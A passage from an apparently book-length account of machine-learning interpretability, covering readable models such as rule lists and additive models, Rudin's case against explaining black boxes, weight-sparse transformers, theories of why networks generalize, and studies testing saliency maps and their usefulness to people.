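Attribution methods explain a trained network without changing it. Some researchers thought this was the wrong place to start. One group wanted to replace networks with models that people can read, at least where mistakes have serious consequences. Another group kept the networks and looked for a mathematical theory of why training produces good networks.

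### Programs that search for a readable answer

Eureqa, the program with which Lipson and Schmidt rediscovered laws of motion, searches for formulas that fit data and contains no neural network. According to Scientific American, it starts with random combinations of building blocks such as +, −, sine and cosine, and changes their terms by a process modelled on Darwinian evolution. It keeps the formulas that fit the data better and starts the next round from them. Suppose the data record the position of a weight bouncing on a spring at each time t. The formula 3t fits badly, sin(t) fits better because it goes up and down, and after many rounds 2·sin(1.5t) may fit almost perfectly. Eureqa then proposes experiments to test its formulas.

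The finished formula is the model, so the explanation cannot differ from the calculation. But the formula is hard to find, because the number of possible sequences of building blocks grows rapidly with length. With ten building blocks, there are 100,000 sequences of five blocks and 10^20 sequences of twenty, and a formula for recognising a dog in a photograph would need far more than twenty blocks.

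The Automatic Statistician, which Zoubin Ghahramani of the University of Cambridge published in 2015, turned raw data into a written report. It described measurements over time by adding or multiplying simple patterns, such as a straight trend, a repeating cycle and a smooth drift, as long as the better fit justified the extra complexity. It then turned each pattern into a sentence. For a well-known record of monthly airline passengers, it described a steady rise and a yearly cycle that grew larger over time. Ghahramani considered this openness critical for science, and pointed out that banks in many countries must by law tell customers why they refuse a loan.

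### Additive models and rule lists

Two other kinds of readable model suit tables of facts about people, such as medical or credit records. A generalized additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = c + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + f12(x1, x2) + …

Training determines the shape of each curve, and a person can look at the curves one at a time. In 2013, Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and others published an extension that adds terms with two inputs. Modeling an alarm that sounds only if both of its smoke detectors are triggered requires such a term, because no sum of two separate curves gives 0 for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 1 for (1, 1). The extension stops at pairs, which can still be drawn as a flat picture. Caruana's group applied such a model to the pneumonia records. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, but doctors could correct that term without changing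 the others.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that applies decides the case. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
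3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS learned it from records in Broward County, Florida. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long. But later rules cannot undo an earlier rule's mistakes, so if the first two rules alone score worse than the best complete list so far, the program can discard every list that begins with them. Shortcuts like this let CORELS find the best list for the Florida data in under a minute and prove that no other list scores better. Older rule-learning programs added one condition at a time and never revised earlier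 choices, and Rudin notes that they might use 200 conditions where five would do.

### The case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, used such models to argue that researchers should stop explaining black boxes in medicine, criminal justice and other fields where errors do serious harm. The core of the argument is short:

1. An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the black box.
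2. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and people cannot tell which. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong one time in ten.
3. When the data consist of meaningful facts, a readable model is usually about as accurate as a black box.
4. So for serious decisions, people should use the readable model.

The first premise fits TREPAN's trees and LIME's weighted sums, which imitate a model. It fits gradients less well, because a gradient is an exact measurement, though people may misread it. Even a close imitation can mislead, as Rudin shows with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use for bail and parole. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that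 uses race can imitate a score that doesn't use it.

Complicated scores also cause practical trouble. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, a form has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot allow for it. The four lines above leave it out too, but anyone who reads them can see that. A defence lawyer can also see that the first line flags every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no earlier offence, and can object.

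On the Florida records, the rule list and COMPAS made similar numbers of each kind of error. This is good evidence that a court gains no accuracy by using the secret score instead of the rule list, but COMPAS is a weak stand-in for a neural network. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin writes that it would be readable if its owner published it. COMPAS is opaque only because it is secret, the first of Burrell's senses, whereas deep networks stay opaque after publication.

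Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate, readable models often exist. A finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which Rudin calls a Rashomon set. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. D'Amour and colleagues saw a danger in having so many equally good models, because chance determines which one an engineer gets, while Rudin sees an opportunity for people to choose. Rudin's argument doesn't prove that a simple model exists for a given problem, and even where one does, a program still has to find it.

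### The 2018 credit challenge

The credit-scoring company FICO provided the best test of the third premise in 2018, when it invited researchers to predict who would default on a loan and to explain the predictions. According to Rudin, the organisers expected a black box with an explanation attached. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, instead submitted an additive model whose whole calculation a customer could follow.

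The model sorts 23 facts about an applicant into ten groups, such as "delinquency" and the length of the credit history. Each group produces its own estimate of the risk, and a weighted sum of the ten gives the final estimate. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) shows how one group works. Its only input is a risk rating from an outside agency, where a higher number means a safer customer. Every applicant with a rating starts at −1.094 points. A rating below 81 adds 0.768, below 76 another 0.595, below 71 another 0.748 and below 64 another 0.782. An applicant rated 33 gets all four additions and scores 1.799, which the model converts to a risk of 81.9%. An applicant rated 78 scores −0.326. Training is not allowed to make any of the four additions negative, so a worse rating can never reduce the estimated risk, a guarantee that an ordinary network does not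 give.

The same study compared the model with many others, both on the original facts and on facts recoded into steps like these:

| Model | Accuracy, recoded facts | Accuracy, original facts |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model with ten groups | 73.8% | not applicable |
| XGBoost (many decision trees combined) | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Neural network, 2 layers | 73.1% | 68.4% |
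| Neural network, 8 layers | 72.2% | 67.4% |
| Single decision tree | 71.2% | 70.2% |

The leading scores are too close to rank, since accuracy varied by about two points from one part of the data to another. Recoding the facts helped the two networks by almost five points, far more than the choice of model did. Rudin found something similar when predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1%, but readable results exposed faults in the data, and correcting those faults brought a real improvement.

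Chen and colleagues won a prize from FICO, and Rudin took the result as proof that a black box had never been necessary. FICO concluded nearly the opposite when it announced the winners, from IBM, Duke and New York University, saying that complex algorithms "can also be explainable". It had scored the leading entry partly on how quickly a data scientist could get through the explanations and how useful they were, neither of which measures whether the explanations were faithful.

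Companies also have a reason to keep a black box. Chen and colleagues doubted that FICO would want to publish a readable model, because anyone could then use it without paying. Rudin therefore proposed banning black boxes for certain serious decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. If that rule was not adopted, she proposed that sellers at least have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. European law instead lets a company satisfy the right to an explanation without changing its model.

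### Where the facts are not given

In 2016 Scientific American reported the main objection, that readable methods may work well on problems someone has already described as a set of facts but do worse at perception, where the facts have to come from raw data. Chen and colleagues more or less agree. They expected a readable model to succeed because each of the 23 inputs already meant something, so the model did not have to construct meaningful features. With photographs, constructing those features is the main part of the task. The loss in accuracy can be large. Frosst and Hinton's tree for handwritten digits made four times as many errors as the network it copied.

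For images, Rudin proposes a network with an additional "prototype" layer. During training, this layer picks out parts of the training pictures, such as the head and throat of a typical clay-colored sparrow. Given a new photograph, the network measures how closely parts of it resemble each prototype, and a weighted sum of the resemblances decides the species. Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the original networks. Unlike a saliency map added later, the resemblances determine the answer. But ordinary deep layers still calculate them, so a birdwatcher can see that the network matched two heads and cannot tell whether it matched their colour, their outline or the blurred leaves behind them.

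### Language models with few connections

In late 2025 researchers at OpenAI tried to make a language model readable by changing how they trained it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

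They wrote 20 simple tests in which the model had to choose between two next tokens. For each test they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task while every other neuron or channel was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One test asks whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on which mark opened it. The circuit has nine connections:

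1. One neuron near the start of the model becomes active at either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position.
3. The copied signal raises the score of the matching closing mark.

Removing this small circuit from an otherwise complete model badly damaged its performance on the test, so the model was really using it.

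A second circuit decides whether to close one square bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and closes two if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05, so the researchers predicted that in long lists the model would close one bracket when it should close two, a mistake nobody had observed. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake, making the model close two brackets instead of one. Predicting failures from the mechanism supports Batra's argument for understanding networks, although this was a very small model.

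Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and don't expect them ever to rival the leading models. The researchers could not increase the number of nonzero weights beyond tens of millions without losing readability. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day, and they had chosen those three because they looked simple. They also trained sparse models to run in parallel with an ordinary one, with a translation between the two at every layer. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed what the ordinary one wrote, but these results are preliminary.

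Finding short circuits for hand-picked tests doesn't show how much of the rest of the model is readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights from one of these models. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied repaired at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%. On text not used to write the rules, 15% of the nonzero weights had rules that reliably passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model. This is a large improvement, but about 85% of the nonzero weights still lack a short description.

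### Networks that memorise noise

Theorists instead asked why a network does well on examples it has never seen, even when it has many more weights than training examples and so should be able to memorise them.

The standard account of such success, which researchers call generalization, was that a good model is too limited to memorise. A straight line can't pass through 100 randomly placed points, so if it does pass through 100 measurements, the pattern is probably real. Theorists measured a model's freedom with quantities such as its Rademacher complexity. For n examples, label each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function h in the model's repertoire that agrees best with the tosses:

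R = average over tosses of [ the largest possible value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the toss for example xᵢ. R is close to 0 if the model can't fit coin tosses, and 1 if it can fit every possible set of tosses. The theory guarantees, roughly, that the error on new examples exceeds the training error by no more than R. When R is 1, the guarantee is useless, because no error rate can exceed 100% anyway.

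In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues in effect ran the coin-toss test on real networks. They gave each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 a random label from the ten categories, then trained standard networks without changing any settings. One frog might now be labelled a truck and the next a ship, so there was no pattern linking pictures to labels for the networks to learn.

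| Network | Weights | New pictures, after true labels | Training pictures, random labels | New pictures, after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks learned the meaningless labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer than usual. They could also fit pictures made of random static. On ImageNet, a network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories.

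Memorising of this kind takes surprisingly few adjustable numbers. The hidden neurons of Network A compute max(0, s) and max(0, s − 1), where s is the sum of the inputs. At s = 1 only the first is active, so its weight can be set to give any desired output. At s = 2 both are active, and the second neuron's weight can be set to give any output there without changing the output at s = 1. A third neuron, max(0, s − 2), would do the same for s = 3, and so on. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network built in this way can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each with 2n + d adjustable numbers. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072, and the networks in the table had more than ten times as many.

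A common reply was that engineers use regularization to keep large networks from memorising their training data. Regularization includes measures such as penalising large weights or training on randomly cropped pictures. When Zhang and colleagues switched these measures off, the Inception network's accuracy on new pictures fell modestly, from 89.05% to 85.75%. With such measures on, a network could still learn about 90% of the random ImageNet labels.

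The same network, trained by the same procedure, therefore generalized well with true labels and not at all with random ones. The network and procedure alone cannot explain this difference, so an explanation must also involve the data. It must account for why training finds a pattern that generalizes when one exists, even though the network could have memorised the training data instead.

Part of the answer may be that training tends toward certain solutions even when many others fit the data equally well. Suppose a model with two weights has to satisfy w1 + w2 = 2. Infinitely many pairs do, including (5, −3). Training that starts from (0, 0) changes both weights equally and ends at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest weights, although the equation doesn't require small weights. Zhang and colleagues pointed out this effect in linear models, but added that it doesn't explain why some network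 designs generalize better than others. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces similar puzzles in simple linear models and argues that decades-old theory can explain them, if one thinks of a flexible model with a mild bias toward simple solutions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from the puzzle of why a learning algorithm generalizes well when the range of functions it can learn isn't simple. Researchers broadly agree that networks tend toward simple solutions, but they haven't agreed on a definition of simplicity that fits real networks.

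### Learning as forgetting

Naftali Tishby, a physicist and computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposed that a network generalizes by forgetting. Of everything in a picture, a good hidden layer should keep what helps to predict the label and lose the rest. The information bottleneck, an idea he had published with colleagues in 1999, makes this precise. If X is the input, Y the label and T the hidden layer's activations, the ideal layer minimises

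I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y)

I(X; T) is the mutual information between X and T, the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. The constant β sets the weight given to each bit about the label. In Network A, the four possible inputs are equally likely, so the input carries 2 bits. The hidden layer gives the same activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its activations don't show which of the two values was 1. They carry 1.5 bits about the input, which include the 1 bit needed for the answer.

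In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured these quantities in small networks during training. They saw a short phase in which the layers gained information about the label, then a long one in which the layers lost information about the input. They thought this second phase, compression, was why deep networks generalize, and they attributed the compression to the randomness of training on a few examples at a time.

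Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed each of these points in 2018. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used neurons whose activations always lie between −1 and 1, and had estimated information by sorting activations into bins. As weights grow during training, more activations move close to the two limits and land in the same bins, which looks like forgetting. With the more common neurons that compute max(0, sum), Saxe and colleagues found no general compression phase, and those networks generalized too. Compression also appeared without the randomness, when they trained on all examples at once. They found that layers do lose information about parts of the input irrelevant to the task, but while the network is learning the rest. This supports a weaker form of Tishby's idea, without the separate phase that was supposed to explain generalization.

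### Alchemy

Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, publicly criticized the lack of theory in December 2017, at the same conference where Caruana and LeCun took opposite sides in a debate on interpretability. Accepting an award for a paper he had written ten years earlier with Benjamin Recht, one of Zhang's co-authors, he told the audience that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists made real contributions to metallurgy and glass-making, he said, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. One of his examples was batch normalization, a step that rescales activations during training. He said nearly everyone used it because it worked, and repeated an explanation that had hardly any evidence behind it. He asked for more simple experiments and simple theorems. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Brief introduction to deep learning and the "Alchemy" controversy* describes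 the worry as a concern that scientific standards were slipping amid rapid progress.

LeCun replied online that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineers had built telescopes before the theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He thought it dangerous to criticise a field because its theory had not caught up with practice, since that attitude had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years even though they worked. Telescopes and steam engines did come before the theories, but that doesn't answer Rahimi's complaint that people had accepted an explanation of batch normalization without testing it.

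### What theory can explain in 2026

Nine years later, in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede that training large models "remains more alchemy than science". They also cite the steam engine, as a reason to expect a theory to emerge. They call this theory "learning mechanics" and want it to predict measurable averages, such as a network's error, as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

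Some pieces of a theory of learning already exist. If engineers remove the max(0, …) step from a deep network, its training becomes simple enough to solve exactly in certain cases. Starting from small weights, such a network learns the strongest link between inputs and outputs first and weaker ones later. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Theorists have worked out what happens as layers become infinitely wide. Depending on how engineers scale the starting weights, the hidden features either hardly change during training or adapt to the data. Engineers can use this work to choose settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one.

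Researchers found other regularities by measurement. A language model's error falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as engineers add data, weights or computing power, but nobody can yet calculate in advance how steep the curve will be. Another regularity involves how sharply the error landscape curves. If the curvature in some direction is c and the step size is η, one training step multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηc. In the first section's training example, c was 2 and η was 0.1, so the distance shrank from 0.5 to 0.4. If c is more than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than it started. In experiments that use all the training examples at every step, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stops at that value, but they have a much weaker explanation for why it rises.

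Simon and colleagues also say that the field lacks a general solvable model of a realistic deep network, an agreed account of the simplicity that training favours, and a mathematical definition of a feature. They expect progress on such questions within a decade.

Even a complete theory of this kind would leave much about trained networks unexplained. Simon and colleagues write that it would be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself, and they compare it to physics and the study of features and circuits to biology. The hidden layers of networks A and B, for example, both keep 1.5 bits about the input and 1 bit about the answer, so they rate equally under the information bottleneck, although one network adds its inputs and the other compares them. A theory might correctly predict the average score of McCoy's 100 copies of BERT, and even how widely they would differ on the harder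 test, without revealing which copies ignored word order. The rule that networks learn strong patterns first would have suggested that ALVINN would rely on the clearest guide to the road, but Pomerleau found out that this was the grass only by studying that particular network, including its responses to many test images.

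## 2018 to 2024: the explanations are tested

In the cases that made attribution methods popular, people could check the maps using common sense. They knew, for example, that a copyright tag has nothing to do with horses. A doctor looking at a map for an unfamiliar scan usually can't check it this way. Sundararajan and colleagues had tried to find an experiment that could tell good attribution methods from bad ones, but had given up. From 2018, other researchers devised several such experiments, and many popular methods did badly in them.

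### Maps from networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network's saliency maps change when what it has learned is destroyed. They replaced the weights of an Inception network trained on ImageNet with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output, and made a new map for the same picture after each step. By the end, the network had the same design but nothing it had learned was left. If the map still looked the same, it couldn't be explaining anything the network had learned.

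Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back, stayed the same however many layers they randomised. So did maps that combine guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, although Selvaraju and colleagues' online workers had found these combined maps the easiest to read.

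In the integrated gradients map for a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because black pixels score 0 against a black baseline whatever the weights are. For example, a white digit on a black background shows up in the map of any network.

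In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done, until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. The integrated-gradients maps of these networks still showed the digits clearly enough that an analyst might have accepted the maps as real explanations.

Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Adebayo and colleagues explained why this happens in a network with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the neurons around it are active. The pattern of active neurons is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the weights are random. The edges in a photograph usually belong to the object, so a person who sees them highlighted is likely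 to conclude that the network relied on the object.

Passing this test proves little, because a method that displayed the network's weights in scrambled order would change its output whenever the weights changed, yet explain nothing. Failing may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome depends on the task, since a correct map and a meaningless one can both outline the only object in a picture. The researchers therefore put a digit and a shape into the same picture, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation maps both highlighted the object that determined the answer, and both looked different from the maps of a random network. This version of the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

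The original version of the test has become routine. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied it to networks that locate objects, and researchers have since run similar tests on sparse autoencoders. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used it on a new image model, found that the maps changed a good deal, and inferred that the model used the highlighted regions, which the test cannot establish.

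### Removing the important pixels

If a map marks the pixels that matter, deleting them should make the network less accurate. Researchers had often tested maps this way, but Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found a flaw in the test. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the first network had failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

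Their own test, called remove and retrain, works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy on altered test pictures. Repeat this five times.
4. Compare the result with the accuracy after removing equally many random pixels. A good map should do more damage.

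They first tried it on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 numbers carried any information, and ranked the numbers in the worst possible order, with those 4 last. When they removed numbers in that order without retraining the network, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking had been a good one. But when they retrained the network, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the numbers and only the informative ones were left.

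Hooker and colleagues then tested 18 variants of attribution methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. Gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than random removal, on every collection and at every level. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 15 noisy copies of a picture, did not help. Two close relatives did far better than random removal: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. If a pixel scores 3 in one noisy copy and −3 in another, its average score is 0, but the average of the squares is 9. Both methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why these two methods worked so well.

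| Method | Map when the weights are random | Accuracy after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Higher than after random removal |
| Guided backpropagation | Stays the same | Higher than after random removal |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Higher than after random removal |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Falls clearly, in later tests on CIFAR-10 |

The gradient passes one test because a gradient map depends on the weights, as it should, but it fails the other because the map doesn't pick out the region that holds the information about the label.

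The fairness of the removal test is debatable, because the retrained network is not the one the map was supposed to explain. Suppose an alarm has two smoke detectors that always agree, and the original network used only the first. A perfect map would mark the first detector, but a new network trained without its readings would do just as well, because it could learn to use the second. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this problem and expected accuracy to drop suddenly once all the copies of a piece of information were gone.

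*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a map covered a bird exactly, removing those pixels would leave a bird-shaped hole, and the network could learn to recognize birds from that shape.

The test also seems to favour blurry maps. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM did well on CIFAR-10 and integrated gradients did badly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found the same pattern. With integrated gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. But the researchers also found that smoothing the maps of a method that had scored slightly below Grad-CAM was enough to bring it level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023)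 reports that the bias towards blurry maps is persistent and also affects a related test. This is probably because a network can infer a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a solid patch. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse by design, which may explain some of its good results.

### Radiologists and saliency maps

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared maps from seven attribution methods with the judgement of radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs, and the researchers used their outlines as the correct answers. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings, to show how well people do. The researchers turned the maps into outlines by keeping the areas with high scores. They measured overlap, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover,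 and counted a "hit" whenever a map's highest-scoring point lay inside the correct outline.

All seven methods did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but on average its overlap was about a quarter lower than theirs and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or occurred in several places. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76.2% lower. Grad-CAM had higher overlap than the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation, in which part of the lung fills with fluid or other material.

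The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet among the X-rays it classified correctly, the highest point of the map fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases.

Saporta and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether the maps or the networks were at fault. A network might recognise a disease from a mark that one hospital prints on its X-rays, and a faithful map would then highlight the mark and miss the lung. Agreement with radiologists measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, so it can't settle the question. For a doctor who wants the map to show where the disease is, it points to the wrong place whichever was at fault. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes the maps as promising but perhaps not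 ready for general use.

Another measure led to a different ranking. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, researchers kept only the highest-scoring parts of chest X-rays and measured how well the network could still classify them. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than a random selection (0.683), while a variant of integrated gradients scored 0.735. But the researchers found Grad-CAM's maps more focused and easier to interpret, and they advised caution in using the measure. Other researchers had shown that people can deliberately manipulate explanations, so a good score on any of these tests does not protect against someone who wants to mislead.

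### What attribution scores cannot tell

People often read an attribution score as the answer to a "what if" question. If income has a positive score, a rejected loan applicant may conclude that earning more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large group of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, such conclusions can be no better than guesses. The methods in this group have two properties:

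- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score that it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Consider two models that depend only on income x, with a baseline of x = 0:

P(x) = x

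Q(x) = min(3x, 2 − x)

Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 for an applicant with x = 1. Completeness therefore requires any such method to give income a score of 1 in both. But Q rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls, so a slightly higher income would help this applicant under P and hurt them under Q. The score correctly measures how much the output differs from the baseline, not how a small change in income would affect it.

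By the theorem, pairs like this always exist when two conditions hold. First, the input must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. A baseline such as a black image or an ordinary set of training data normally meets this condition. Second, the family of possible models must include models that behave in any way the user might want to distinguish near the input and that consist of a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

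Now take any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, and any rule for telling them apart from the scores alone. Specificity is the rule's chance of being right, in the worst case, when the first behaviour is the true one. Sensitivity is the same for the second. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with a probability of 1/2 for each. A rule that correctly identifies every rising model 90% of the time will, in the worst case, correctly identify a falling one no more than 10% of the time.

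This result covers the worst case, and training might produce only well-behaved models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the effect on the output with the score each method gave that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both on whether raising or lowering the input increased the output and on whether the output changed much at all. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data. On images every method was close to guessing, but those tests covered single pixels, which few users would ask about.

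Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials as an example of this mistake. The researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on a trial's result for patient survival, but the theorem shows that this doesn't follow.

A plain gradient gives a reliable answer if the change to the input is small enough. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. A lender could use the same method to produce the "what if" explanations that the EU's highest court suggested.

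### Do explanations help people?

Faithful explanations and the readable models that Rudin recommends are of little use if people can't do anything with them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either its whole formula or only its predictions. All four versions predicted the same prices for the apartments in the main comparison, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

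In the first experiment, people who saw the formula with two facts were best at predicting the model's output. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The model's formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The most surprising result was that people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The same happened in a second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States.

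In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants were given a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The researchers concluded that the formula had probably overloaded people with detail and kept them from noticing the odd number of bathrooms. The Pittsburgh doctors who noticed the asthma rule were experts reading a model to judge it, whereas the apartment experiments tested members of the public dealing with one case after another, which is closer to how many people would encounter such a model.

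In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran a test that Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed, measuring whether explanations help people predict a neural network's output. Thirty-two students with some training in computer science or statistics gave more than 2,100 answers. The networks judged whether film reviews were positive, or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples with the network's answers and then predicted its answers to new ones. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other version, they saw an input, the network's answer and an explanation, and predicted the network's answer to an altered version of the input. The design ruled out some easy ways to score well, because the explanations never covered the test cases and the network was wrong often enough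 that students couldn't succeed by giving the true answer.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation. LIME improved students' predictions on the income data by 11.25 percentage points, from an average of about 71% before explanations. An explanation that compared the case with a typical example improved predictions about altered inputs by 9.53 points, from about 63%. No other improvement was clearly distinguishable from chance, and no method clearly helped with film reviews. About one of the 20 comparisons would be expected to look significant by chance, so the two improvements are encouraging but not conclusive. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

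### DARPA's programme

The largest organised attempt to make explanations useful came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA planned the explainable AI programme in 2015, invited proposals in August 2016 and funded the work from May 2017 to 2021. The programme was meant for people such as intelligence analysts, who have to decide whether to act on a system's recommendation. Slides from an event for applicants, which DARPA (2025) has put online, list what these users should be able to say afterwards, including "I understand why not", "I know when you fail" and "I know when to trust you".

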